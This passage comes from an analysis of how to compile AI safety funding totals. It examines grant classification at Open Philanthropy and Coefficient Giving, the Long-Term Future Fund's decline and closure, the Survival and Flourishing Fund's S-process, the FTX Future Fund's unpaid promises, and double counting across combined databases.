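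General support for FAR.AI also changed category. Open Philanthropy lists its $625,000 grant, *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, under AI, but it lists the 2024 grant for the same purpose under capacity-building, with an almost identical description of the organisation.

The switch to funds further complicated classification, because old grants now appear under the new names. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS 4.0* lists three grants totalling $1,240,840, for a programme that trains alignment researchers, under "Navigating Transformative AI". That fund did not exist when Open Philanthropy made the grants, and their description places them under community-building. It is unclear whether the funder moved them later or whether their label had always differed from the description.

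The other new fund is harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes it as covering work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, but also says it focuses mainly on risks from advanced AI and bioengineering. The fund pays for research fellowships, career changes and support for the effective altruism movement. Only some of this money belongs in an AI safety total, which will be too high if it includes the whole fund and too low if it leaves the fund out.

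New dates or categories for some grants probably also explain the $12 million drop in this fund's 2025 total in September 2026, as Manifund suspects. Each possibility has a different effect:

- Moving $12 million to the AI fund would raise that fund's 2025 total without any new money, and would leave the sum of the two funds unchanged.
- Changing the date of $12 million from 2025 to 2026 would lower one year and raise the next, shifting the difference between them by $24 million.
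- Moving it to biosecurity would remove it from both AI-related totals.

A compiler can't tell from the yearly totals alone which of these happened. They need saved copies of the full list to trace each missing row to its new place. They should also record their own classification of every grant and change it only to correct a mistake, so that a new label on the funder's website doesn't alter the series.

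### A narrow series and a broad one

No single definition will satisfy everyone who uses the data, so it is better to publish two series. The narrow one counts grants for research or policy work aimed specifically at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. The broad one counts every grant a funder made mainly to reduce risks from AI, including grants for training, field-building, forecasting and general support for organisations that also do other things.

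Applied to the grants above, the definitions give these results:

| Grant | Funder's label | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arb Research's review, $5,000 | Capacity building | Yes | Yes |
| ARENA in 2025, $1.04 million | Capacity building | No | Yes |
| Metaculus's AI tournament, $100,000 | Forecasting | No | Yes |
| OpenAI in 2017, $30 million | AI | No | Yes |
| CSET's three grants, $101.9 million | AI | No | Yes |
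| RAND's gift for its technology center, $6 million | AI | No | Yes |
| RAND's gift for biosecurity, $14 million | Biosecurity | No | No |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Some of CSET's work would fit the narrow definition, so a compiler with a breakdown of its budget could count part of the money. FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant also funds a mix of work, including research staff, a fellowship programme and a governance team. Without a breakdown, the compiler can assign the whole grant to the broad series and show the narrow series as a range.

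If both series grow at about the same rate, the choice of definition matters little. If they diverge, the result should be given as the range between them. Coefficient Giving's totals for technical safety, security and field-building offer a partial check on the broad series. Its 2025 total of $351 million is between the AI fund's $324.3 million and the $409.3 million for both funds together. But Coefficient Giving doesn't say which grants it includes, so matching its yearly total wouldn't prove that individual grants are classified correctly.

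To build the two series, two coders should read the grants and classify them independently, using written rules and without seeing the funder's label, which might sway them. They also need to read grants under neighbouring labels, because the grants under the AI label are enough to calculate p but not r. Suppose the AI label covers $200 million, and the coders judge that $180 million of it counts as AI safety, along with another $120 million under capacity-building, forecasting and other labels. Then p is 180 ÷ 200 = 0.9, r is 180 ÷ (180 + 120) = 0.6, and the true total is $300 million.

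A few grants account for most of the money, so coders can classify every large grant and a random sample of the small ones, then apply the sample's proportions to the remaining small grants. The Opportunities Fund listed only 43 grants for 2025, so two people could read them all in an afternoon. Grants made since mid-2025 will take longer, because most have no description and coders will have to look at recipients' websites. Software can do a first pass, as with the machine-made tags in the *Trace* database, but a person still has to check the large grants.

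The coders should report how often they agreed, adjusted for agreement by chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each mark 80 of 100 grants as relevant, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is fairly good, but kappa counts every grant equally. If the ten disputed grants include one as large as CSET's first grant, the coders' totals could differ by $55 million, so they should publish both totals and the reasons for each large disagreement.

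## The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants have no cause labels. Visitors to EA Funds' grants database can filter by fund, date, grantee and amount, but not by subject. EA Funds pools donations into four funds and is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the effective altruism movement. The Long-Term Future Fund supported projects that might improve humanity's long-run future, including work on pandemics and forecasting as well as AI.

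Most of the fund's grants were small. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes grants of $1,500 to rent computer chips for a researcher's first technical AI safety project, $17,000 to an anonymous biosecurity researcher and $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes $22,000 for meetups of a blog's readers and $200,000 for the founders of Manifold Markets.

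In the outside count from January 2025, the fund's median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. The count also includes an estimate that about two thirds of the fund's 2023 grants concerned AI safety. Applied to that year's $6.67 million, this share gives about $4.3 million for AI safety, assuming that AI grants were about as large as the others. The share also varies with the period. In an early copy of the database, 13 of the 15 grants listed for July to September 2023 are for work on AI, and they account for 92% of the money.

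By the same outside count, only about half of the fund's money over its whole history went to AI safety, so the share had probably risen. Applying two thirds to every year will overstate the early AI safety grants and understate their growth.

### Yearly totals from irregular reports

The fund's written reports don't follow calendar years. Bergal and colleagues cover the 16 months from January 2022 through April 2023, and Zhang and colleagues cover the next 11. Each report has a single payout date, 1 April 2023 for the first and 1 April 2024 for the second. Adding up the grants by payout year gives $0 for 2022, $12.6 million for 2023 and $5.4 million for 2024.

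Spreading each report's payments evenly over the months it covers gives about $9.1 million for 2022 and $6.9 million for 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund reported 263 grants worth about $9.1 million from March 2022 to March 2023, which supports the 2022 estimate. The 2023 estimate is close to the outside count of $6.67 million. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Year | Grants | Amount | Basis |
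|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 1.4 | The fund's report |
| 2022 | about 245 | about 9.1 | Written report, divided by month |
| 2023 | about 184 | 6.67 | Outside count; number of grants from written reports |
| 2024 | 100–200 | 5–6 | Manifund's rounded range |
| 2025 | 20 | 1.16 | Database and the fund's chart |
| 2026 | 13 | 0.69 | Database, 1 November |
| 2026 | 18 | 1.52 | The fund's chart, 1 November |

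The 2020 figure comes from EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), which projected $3 million to $8 million for 2021. Manifund gives its range of $5 million to $6 million for all years "through 2024", which is far too high for 2020 and too low for 2022. A chart based on this range misses the fund's peak and the first stage of its decline.

The written reports also give more than one total for the same period. Bergal and colleagues list $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid, under a heading that gives the total as $12.6 million. The recommended total can include grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid, such as $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. If the fund paid Turner after April 2023, adding the recommended total from one report to the paid total from the next would count that grant twice.

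No written report covers any period after March 2024. For later grants, a compiler has only the database and the chart.

### Why the number of grants matters

In the year to March 2023, the fund gave about an eighth as much money as Open Philanthropy listed under its AI label for 2022, but it made 263 grants, more than five times the 47 rows in Open Philanthropy's list. Even if only half of the fund's grants concerned AI, they would still outnumber those rows nearly three to one. Without the fund's grants, the two funders' combined dollar total would have been only 11% lower, but their combined number of entries would have been 85% lower. A chart in dollars would therefore barely show the loss of most of the individuals and small projects in the record.

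The number of grants is only a rough guide to the number of people supported. The fund gave the researcher Logan Smith four grants of $40,000, one every six months for two years, while a single grant of $115,411 paid a team of five led by Turner. Many descriptions state a term, such as "6-month salary", so someone compiling the data can add up months of work instead, counting Smith's four grants as 24 months.

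Applications show whether a fall in grants reflects less interest or less money. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. In the 11 months to March 2024 it received 75 a month but accepted 19% of them, compared with 37% in the previous period. The fund got about 45% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. The decline from 2022 to 2023 was therefore mostly due to a shortage of money.

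### Grants missing from the database

The fund's chart shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million since 2017, while Manifund finds 700 worth $30.6 million in the database. Five of the 123 missing grants, worth about $0.8 million, appear to be from 2026. The other 118, worth about $4.1 million, must be from before 2025, because the two sources agree exactly for that year.

Privacy requests account for 55% of these missing older grants and a little under half of the missing money. In the period Bergal and colleagues cover, 52 grantees who received $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish their grants. Another 13, who received $529,819, did so in the period Zhang and colleagues cover. In that second period, 25 other grantees asked only for anonymity, so their amounts are still public.

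The share of grantees who asked not to be listed fell from 16% in the first period to 9% in the second, and the database appears to be complete for 2025. Because the gaps are in the earlier years, the fund's true decline was slightly steeper than the database shows.

### Late entries, leadership and closure

From 2022 to 2025, the fund's giving fell by about 87% and its number of grants by about 92%. For 2025, the database and the chart both show 20 grants worth $1,156,340. The chart includes grants that the database lacks in other years, so if the chart is right, the 2025 figure can't be explained by grants being entered late in the database.

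In the second half of October 2026, EA Funds added seven grants dated to the first quarter, more than six months after that quarter had ended. These late entries raised the database's total for the year from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. If the chart's 18 grants include all 13 in the database, the other five average about $166,000, three times the average of the 13. The chart's $1.52 million is therefore the better figure for 2026, and it suggests that giving had begun to recover before the fund closed.

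The 2025 total seems to have been low mainly because the fund lacked leadership. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes the fund as one of three in "maintenance mode pending leadership hires". In April 2026 EA Funds was still hiring someone to lead it full-time, and acknowledged that some applicants to its funds had waited too long for decisions. Money was probably not the limit this time, because the fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, more than three times what it gave in 2025.

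The merger of EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) added a smaller delay. CEA announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that both would pause processing of new grants during June and July 2025. At the earlier rate of about $5.5 million a year, two months of grants come to $0.9 million, or about a fifth of the fall from 2024 to 2025. The pause may account for less than that, since the fund could still approve the delayed applications later in the year.

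The closure came in August 2026, too late to explain any of this, since the database covers grants only through June 2026. It will show up in later data as an absence of grants from the third quarter on.

The reasons for closing help explain the earlier decline. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead wrote that the managers had other valuable work to do, and that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time, these difficulties had limited which grants the lead was willing to consider.

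The post also notes that other funders now make many small grants. BlueDot Impact, the clearest example, launched grants for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity careers in May 2026. By 1 November it had made 95, nearly five times as many as the Long-Term Future Fund made in all of 2025. They averaged about $59,000, close to the fund's 2025 average of $58,000. BlueDot had also made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000. Small grants had therefore not disappeared from the field, although counting the rapid grants with the others would exaggerate the growth in small grants.

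### Where the last $3.7 million went

The fund's managers decided to give about three quarters of the remaining money to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other quarter was a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Lightcone Commons puts the fund's contribution to its round at about $2 million, which leaves about $0.8 million for other grants.

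| Destination | Amount | Where the same money may appear again |
|---|---|---|
| First Lightcone Commons round | about 2.0 | The round's total, expected to be about $45 million |
| Other applicants and projects | about 0.8 | – |
| Transformative AI Fund | about 0.9 | The new fund's own grants |

So about $2.9 million of the $3.7 million could appear twice in a combined series. The chart's 2026 total of $1.52 million probably doesn't include this money yet, because the seed grant and the grants in the database would together come to slightly more than that total.

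The simplest solution is to count money where it reaches the people doing the work, which puts only $0.8 million under the old fund. Funders in a Lightcone Commons round split the cost of projects they both support in proportion to their contributions, so there may be no separate list of what the old fund's $2 million paid for. In a study of who makes funding decisions, however, that $2 million belongs under the old fund, because its managers kept the final say over its allocation. The compiler would then subtract it from the Lightcone Commons total.

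### When a series ends because the fund was reorganised

The series could continue with the Transformative AI Fund if the two funds are similar enough. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* presents the new fund as a replacement. Like the old fund, it takes applications at any time and makes mostly small grants to individuals and new projects. It plans to use the same database, and the old fund's lead is an adviser to the new one.

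The new fund has a different team, and EA Funds gave it a different name so that donors would judge it on its own record. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, had evaluated the old fund in 2023 and relied on it. It treats the replacement as a new fund in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and lists it as not yet evaluated in *Effective Altruism Funds*.

The new fund also has a narrower scope. According to the EA Funds launch announcement, it will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. If it gave $5 million in 2027, all for AI safety, that would be 25% less than the $6.67 million the old fund gave in 2023, but 16% more than the estimated $4.3 million of that which went to AI safety. A series that joins the two funds should therefore include only the AI part of the old fund's grants and show a break in August 2026.

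Joining the two without adjustment can also create false growth. Manifund lists them in one row, with $1.2 million for 2025 and an expected $4 million for 2026. A chart of these figures would show giving more than tripling in the year the old fund closed, mainly because that fund was spending its remaining balance.

A study of the old fund itself should end the series in 2026 and leave later years blank. Zeros would suggest that the fund was still operating and chose to give nothing. Any total for the field should still include the earlier years, or later growth will look too fast.

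To show whether newcomers can still get funding, it is better to organise the series by grant size than by funder. A compiler could count every AI safety grant between, say, $10,000 and $150,000. That series would include the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to 2026, BlueDot's career grants and whatever the Transformative AI Fund publishes. The new fund had listed no grants by 1 November 2026, but it has promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year. Its reports will include unlisted grants in their totals, so its yearly figures should be more complete than the database.

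## The Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2019 to 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes most of its decisions in one or two rounds a year and publishes each round as a single list. The fund organises the evaluation and its donors then decide what to pay, so the lists contain recommendations, some of which never become grants.

### How a round turns opinions into amounts

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, every evaluator enters a curve showing how much value they see in each additional dollar. An algorithm then goes through the evaluators in turn and recommends money for whatever the current evaluator values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The evaluators discuss the results and revise their curves until their last meeting.

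In an invented example, two evaluators have $400,000 to allocate in steps of $100,000. The table shows the value each evaluator assigns to an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Evaluator A: first, second | Evaluator B: first, second |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Y | 6, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 8, 6 |

Evaluator A starts with X, and B chooses Z. On the next turn A chooses Y, because A values a grant to Y at 6 and a second grant to X at 5, and B chooses Z again. Z ends up with $200,000, although A sees no value in it, and X and Y get $100,000 each. Averaging the two evaluators' curves would instead give X $200,000 and Y and Z $100,000 each. The fund prefers taking turns because it wants to support projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. It now also includes a simulated evaluator that uses the averages, and this evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of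 the 2025 recommendations.

The donors also enter curves that represent how much they value letting each evaluator allocate more money. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by an evaluator in a recent round, describes the evaluators as competing to convince the donors. The donors can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

### From recommendation to payment

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the total recommended for each recipient, along with any speculation grant or matching pledge. Speculation grants are faster grants awarded before the round ends, from budgets held by about 40 people. A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient raises money from other donors. The last column of this table shows the total minus both, in thousands of dollars.

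| Recipient | Total recommended | Speculation grant | Matching pledge | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2,035 | 95 | 500 | 1,440 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 1,607 | 215 | 1,392 | 0 |
| Civic AI Security Program | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Secure AI Project | 383 | 520 | 0 | 0 |

The total normally includes the speculation grant, so adding the two would count that grant twice. The Secure AI Project is an exception because its $520,000 speculation grant was larger than the final recommendation. It keeps the full grant, which is $137,000 more than the total shown. Seven recipients kept such excess amounts in 2025, totaling $0.59 million, which is why the fund recommended $34.33 million but expected its donor to distribute $34.92 million.

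$6.15 million of the recommended money, or 18%, had reached recipients when the fund published these figures. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment, and $9.71 million depended on matching donations, including $0.88 million first awarded as speculation grants.

The other $8.83 million in matching pledges went to 29 recipients, who would have to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere to claim all of it. GovAI's pledge, for example, pays 25 cents for each outside dollar, so claiming the full $696,000 requires $2.78 million in donations. Only four of the pledges, worth $1.88 million, had deadlines in 2025. Recipients could claim the other $6.95 million well into 2026, and the 2025 total includes any part they never claim.

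Payments can also exceed what the evaluators recommend. In the second round of 2023, the evaluators recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) is a separate list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn agreed to fund. The fund publishes them for other donors to consider, so a compiler should leave them out unless a donor funds them.

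### Yearly totals and the dates behind them

The fund charts yearly totals on its homepage and lists totals for each round through 2024 in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* (2025). The table compares the two in millions of dollars. The announced figures for 2025 and 2026 come from those years' rounds.

| Year | Rounds | Sum of announced totals | Homepage chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 2.0 | – |
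| 2020 | 2 | 5.4 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | 19.4 | – |
| 2022 | 2 | 18.1 | 16 |
| 2023 | 2 | 42.3 | 33 |
| 2024 | 2 | 24.0 | 41 |
| 2025 | 1 | 34.9 | 35 |
| 2026 | 1 so far | 63.6 | 64 |

The homepage also gives a total of about $216 million since the fund began. Subtracting the chart's figures for 2022 to 2026 leaves $27 million for the first three years, which nearly matches the $26.8 million in the announcements. The early announcements can therefore extend the chart back to 2019.

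From 2023 to 2024, the chart shows a 24% rise, while the announced totals fall by 43%. Much of the difference comes from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest donor was also Tallinn. At his request, the fund included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in its announcement for the second half of 2023. Without them, the announced total for 2023 is $32.7 million, which matches the chart.

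The grants announced for 2024 total $17 million less than the chart shows. That year the fund set up an Initiative Committee to make grants without applications, which may explain part of the gap. The chart is better for a yearly series because it seems to include giving outside the rounds, but the Lightspeed grants then need a separate line.

All of these totals include grants outside AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the 2025 round, or roughly $29 million, went to AI, and about 7% to biosecurity. The rest supported causes including fertility, longevity and mathematics research. The outside count from January 2025 put the fund's 2023 AI safety giving, including Lightspeed, at about $30 million, or 71% of the announced total. These estimates suggest that AI giving barely changed between 2023 and 2025, although the two analyses may have differed in which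 grants they counted as AI.

The AI share of the fund's grants could fall in 2026. The fund planned three extra rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Together they could add as much as $12 million to the yearly total but little to AI safety funding. The fund had not published their results by 1 November.

Because the fund announces a whole round at once, a monthly chart shows one or two spikes a year separated by long gaps. Yearly totals are smoother, but a short delay can still distort them. According to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), the fund planned to distribute money from its second 2021 round at the end of November. If a compiler dated that round to January 2022, the 2021 total would drop from $19.4 million to $9.8 million and the 2022 total would rise from $18.1 million to $27.7 million,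 turning a 7% fall between the two years into a near-tripling.

### Estimates, revisions and donors in 2026

The fund estimated that its 2026 main round would distribute $14 million to $28 million. It first recommended $64.58 million, more than twice the upper end of that range. The revised total was $63.13 million across 115 grants.

The first published total was revised by only about 2%, but the advance estimate was a poor guide to the later total. The fund had also exceeded its estimates for the 2024 and 2025 main rounds, so filling in a missing year with an estimate would risk a large error.

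Recommendations exceeded estimates in 2026 mainly because of the Freedom Track, one of the fund's two specialised groups of evaluators. Its evaluators recommended $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The Main Track's $13.49 million was within its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Tracks are a poor substitute for cause labels, because all evaluators can recommend money for most applications. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million.

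On 3 October, the fund withdrew its recommendation to an individual researcher, which probably explains only part of the $1.45 million cut. The average recommendation in the round was about $549,000, and the same researcher's recommendation in 2025 was $258,000. The fund objected to public statements by the researcher that it learned of after the announcement. It also removed the researcher from the list, so a total based on the revised list would omit the speculation grant the fund had already paid.

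Some recommendations never reached the list. Manifund quotes Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the rounds, as writing in September that process problems had kept the company from handling some applications that evaluators wanted to fund.

Tallinn funded $34.10 million of the revised total, slightly less than the $34.33 million recommended from his money in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz funded the other $29.03 million. The fund's recommendations grew by 84% in a year, and all of that growth came from Moskovitz, who was already a main donor to Coefficient Giving.

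At least two earlier rounds had more than one donor, although Manifund calls this one the first. Jed McCaleb joined Tallinn as a donor in the second round of 2021, and the Future of Life Institute funded about $1.55 million in the second round of 2023. The round the institute joined in 2024 was probably the $4.1 million one on hardware safeguards for AI chips, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Tallinn as the only donor to the main round.

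### Tallinn's giving outside the lists

The fund's lists also seem to omit much of Tallinn's own giving. In an online discussion of early investment in the AI company Anthropic, one participant asked why evaluators still couldn't make some of the grants they wanted, even though the fund's grants had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. The donor who replied cited cryptocurrency prices and how much of their wealth they could readily turn into cash, and added that "about half of my philanthropy" was not on the page.

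The donor was almost certainly Tallinn. The other participant addressed the donor as someone who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round alongside Moskovitz, and elsewhere named Moskovitz and Tallinn as the investors in that round.

If the $41 million for 2024 was all Tallinn's and made up half of Tallinn's giving, Tallinn gave about $82 million that year. But the remark is too vague to justify doubling the fund's totals. It was informal and didn't give a year, and the unlisted half may include causes other than AI safety.

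Tallinn's unlisted giving could reverse the trend in the chart, which falls from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025. If the listed share of his giving dropped from 50% to 40%, his total giving rose from $82 million to $87.5 million. If the share instead rose from 50% to 60%, his total fell to about $58 million. New ways to give can also change the share. For example, the $10 million that Tallinn tentatively offered Lightcone Commons would not appear in this fund's lists.

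In the same discussion, Tallinn said that the amount given each year tends to follow his net worth. The fund's totals may therefore rise or fall with the markets even if his view of AI safety stays the same. The 7% fall in announced totals in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed, fits this explanation, but one small change is weak evidence.

The 2026 round may also be exposed to a fall in AI companies' valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, having two donors gives the fund little protection against a crash, because both could have less to give in the same year.

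## Adding the records together

Each funder's list covers only that funder's giving, so a total for the field has to combine several lists. But funders also give money to other funders, which pass it on as grants of their own. This is called regranting. The original gift appears in one list and the grants it paid for appear in another, so adding the lists counts the same dollars twice.

### Two rules for regranted money

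According to the outside count from January 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023. The fund made $6.67 million in grants that year, about $4.3 million of it for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants came to about $46 million.

A compiler can remove the overlap by counting money either at the final recipient or at the first donor. The first method leaves out transfers between funders and records money only when it reaches the people who do the work. The second records money when it leaves the original donor and leaves out the grants that an intermediary makes with it. The table shows the results of both methods in millions of dollars. It assumes that the fund gave away exactly what it received in 2023 and spent the same share of every donor's money on AI safety, so about $2.0 million of Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million counts.

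| Method | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund | The fund's other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both lists | 49.1 | 4.3 | – | 53.4 |
| Counting at the final recipient | 46.0 | 4.3 | – | 50.3 |
| Counting at the first donor | 48.0 | – | 2.3 | 50.3 |

Simply adding the records overstates the total by about 6%. The first-donor and final-recipient rules give the same total here only because the fund's income matches its grants. In practice, intermediaries hold money for a while before regranting it. Good Ventures dates an award of $5,026,513 for EA Funds to December 2023, and EA Funds almost certainly regranted little of it before January. The first-donor rule counts that money in 2023, while the final-recipient rule counts most of it in 2024 or later.

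The public records don't contain a $3.1 million grant to the Long-Term Future Fund. Good Ventures describes two grants to EA Funds, apparently from February 2023, totalling $3,150,000. Of this, $150,000 was for operating costs and the rest was for regranting through both the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Good Ventures lists another $3,370,000 for the same purposes in May. The December award brings the year's total to $11.5 million, but these records don't show how much went to each fund.

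Open Philanthropy also offered to match small donors' gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund two to one, up to $3.5 million. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, donors had used up the offer by 21 December 2023. If Open Philanthropy paid the full match that year, it gave the fund more than $3.1 million.

Open Philanthropy filed the $3,150,000 under building the community that works on catastrophic risks, not under AI. A compiler who selects grants by the AI label therefore hasn't counted this money, and subtracting it to avoid double counting would make the total too low.

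Subtracting can also remove too much when several donors share a grant. An earlier compiler dropped every GiveWell grant that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor. If Open Philanthropy paid $2 million of a $10 million grant, this would lose $8 million from other donors. Rubens instead removed the overlap between Open Philanthropy and GiveWell from Open Philanthropy's figures.

The final-recipient rule is better for totaling what the field received, but it relies on the intermediary's published list, which omits grants that recipients asked to keep private. The first-donor rule includes that money and is better for studying who paid, but it requires knowing where every fund's income came from.

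The final-recipient rule can also make one funder seem to shrink and another seem to grow. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed over its career-transition grants to BlueDot Impact, along with money to pay for them. Those grants will appear under BlueDot, although much of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving.

### The FTX Future Fund's promises

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched in February 2022. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Fortune, 2022), more than any of the other funders had been giving, but it soon collapsed.

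By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million. Fortune reports that $160 million had been awarded by 1 September, but ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million from regrantors, people the fund had given budgets for recommending grants. Regrantors were responsible for 60 of the 76 AI grants made by mid-June, so leaving out their grants would make the record of AI safety funding especially incomplete.

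The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). An unnamed source in Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* said that about $90 million of the promised money would never be paid. That is 43% of the $210 million.

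The fund's website was an unreliable record even before the collapse. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down a $7.5 million grant, and the research organisation MITRE turned down $485,000 and asked the fund to take the grant off its site. A commenter on *Announcing the Future Fund* noticed that a $470,000 grant listed on 31 August had later disappeared.

Some recipients then gave money back. The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. It agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues*. *BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative returned everything it had received from FTX. By the time of a court-appointed examiner's report, quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*, the bankruptcy estate had recovered about $70 million from more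 than 50 nonprofits across all causes without going to court.

Many people with small AI safety grants probably kept them. FTX's lawyers had concluded that recovering the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in, although many recipients of less than $50,000 did get letters asking for the money. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims in the US bankruptcy case passed in November 2024, except for recipients who had agreed to extend it.

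The outside count puts the Future Fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million from February to August 2022, which is too high if many grants went unpaid. It leaves out grants made after 1 August because the estate was most likely to reclaim payments from the three months before the bankruptcy. This cut-off excludes only some of the money at risk, since the US arm of Effective Ventures returned everything it had received from FTX in 2022, regardless of the month.

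The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much the choice affects the comparison with 2023. The 2022 base is $72.3 million from Open Philanthropy, roughly $13 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The last two figures are estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund figure is 71% of its grants, which was its AI share in 2023, and the Long-Term Future Fund figure is half of its grants. The middle row assumes that the Future Fund left 43% of its AI grants unpaid, the same share as for its grants overall.

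| Future Fund grants included | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | −11% |
| Estimated payments, $18 million | 108 | 80 | −26% |
| All promises, $32 million | 122 | 80 | −34% |

The middle row probably understates payments, because the fund had more time to pay its early grants than its later ones. It also does not account for repayments. Funding falls in every row, but the fall is three times as large when all the promises are counted. The best chart would show the $32 million as a separate, unfilled part of the 2022 bar.

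When a grant is repaid, it is also unclear which year's total to reduce. GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and passed it on in May 2022. In May 2024 it returned $625,000 to FTX's estate from its own unrestricted funds, so the charities it had supported lost nothing. That money wasn't for AI safety, but the same could happen to any regranted money. Under the final-recipient rule, the 2022 total doesn't change, and GiveWell had $625,000 less to grant in 2024. Under the first-donor rule, GiveWell's other donors replace FTX as the source of $625,000.

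### Three attempts at a combined record

The outside count from January 2025 charts AI safety funding from 2014 to 2024. The Donations List Website, which Vipul Naik began developing in 2017, records public donations across many causes. Manifund's Trace, from August 2026, is much larger than the funder lists or the outside count. *Announcing Trace* reports $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders, going back to 2003.

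| | Outside count | Donations List Website | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Major funders' lists, with an "Other" category | Donations that individuals and foundations have made public | Funders' lists, tax filings, recipients' disclosures and other compilations |
| Overlap | Leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund | Keeps each transfer, with separate donor and recipient pages | No published rule for removing transfers |
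| Funders that don't report | Mostly absent | Mostly absent | Rough estimates, marked as such |
| Main weakness for a trend | Includes Future Fund promises | Irregular updates and inconsistent cause labels | Estimates and overlapping sources |

The Donations List Website is better for tracing money than for totalling it. In *Donations List Website*, Rice describes using it to look for money that went from Open Philanthropy to other organisations, and then from them or their staff to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tracing money this way requires a record of every donation along the route, but adding those records together counts the same money more than once.

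The same grant can also enter Trace from two sources. According to Manifund, Trace draws on Coefficient Giving's lists and on Naik's data, which includes Open Philanthropy's older grants. It also uses both the Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists and a separate record of Jaan Tallinn's donations. Software can remove exact duplicates, but funders revise amounts. If one source lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's 2022 grant at $30,000 and another lists the revised $40,000, removing identical entries would leave both.

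Trace's total of $2.8 billion is therefore hard to check. Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving's listed AI grants, including the Opportunities Fund since 2025, come to about $1.1 billion. Adding all grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund brings the sum to about $1.35 billion. The other half must come from other funders, wider categories, estimates or overlap. If Trace counts the Future of Life Institute's $372.7 million in grants for 2022, much of which probably went to related bodies, those grants alone make up 13% of the total.

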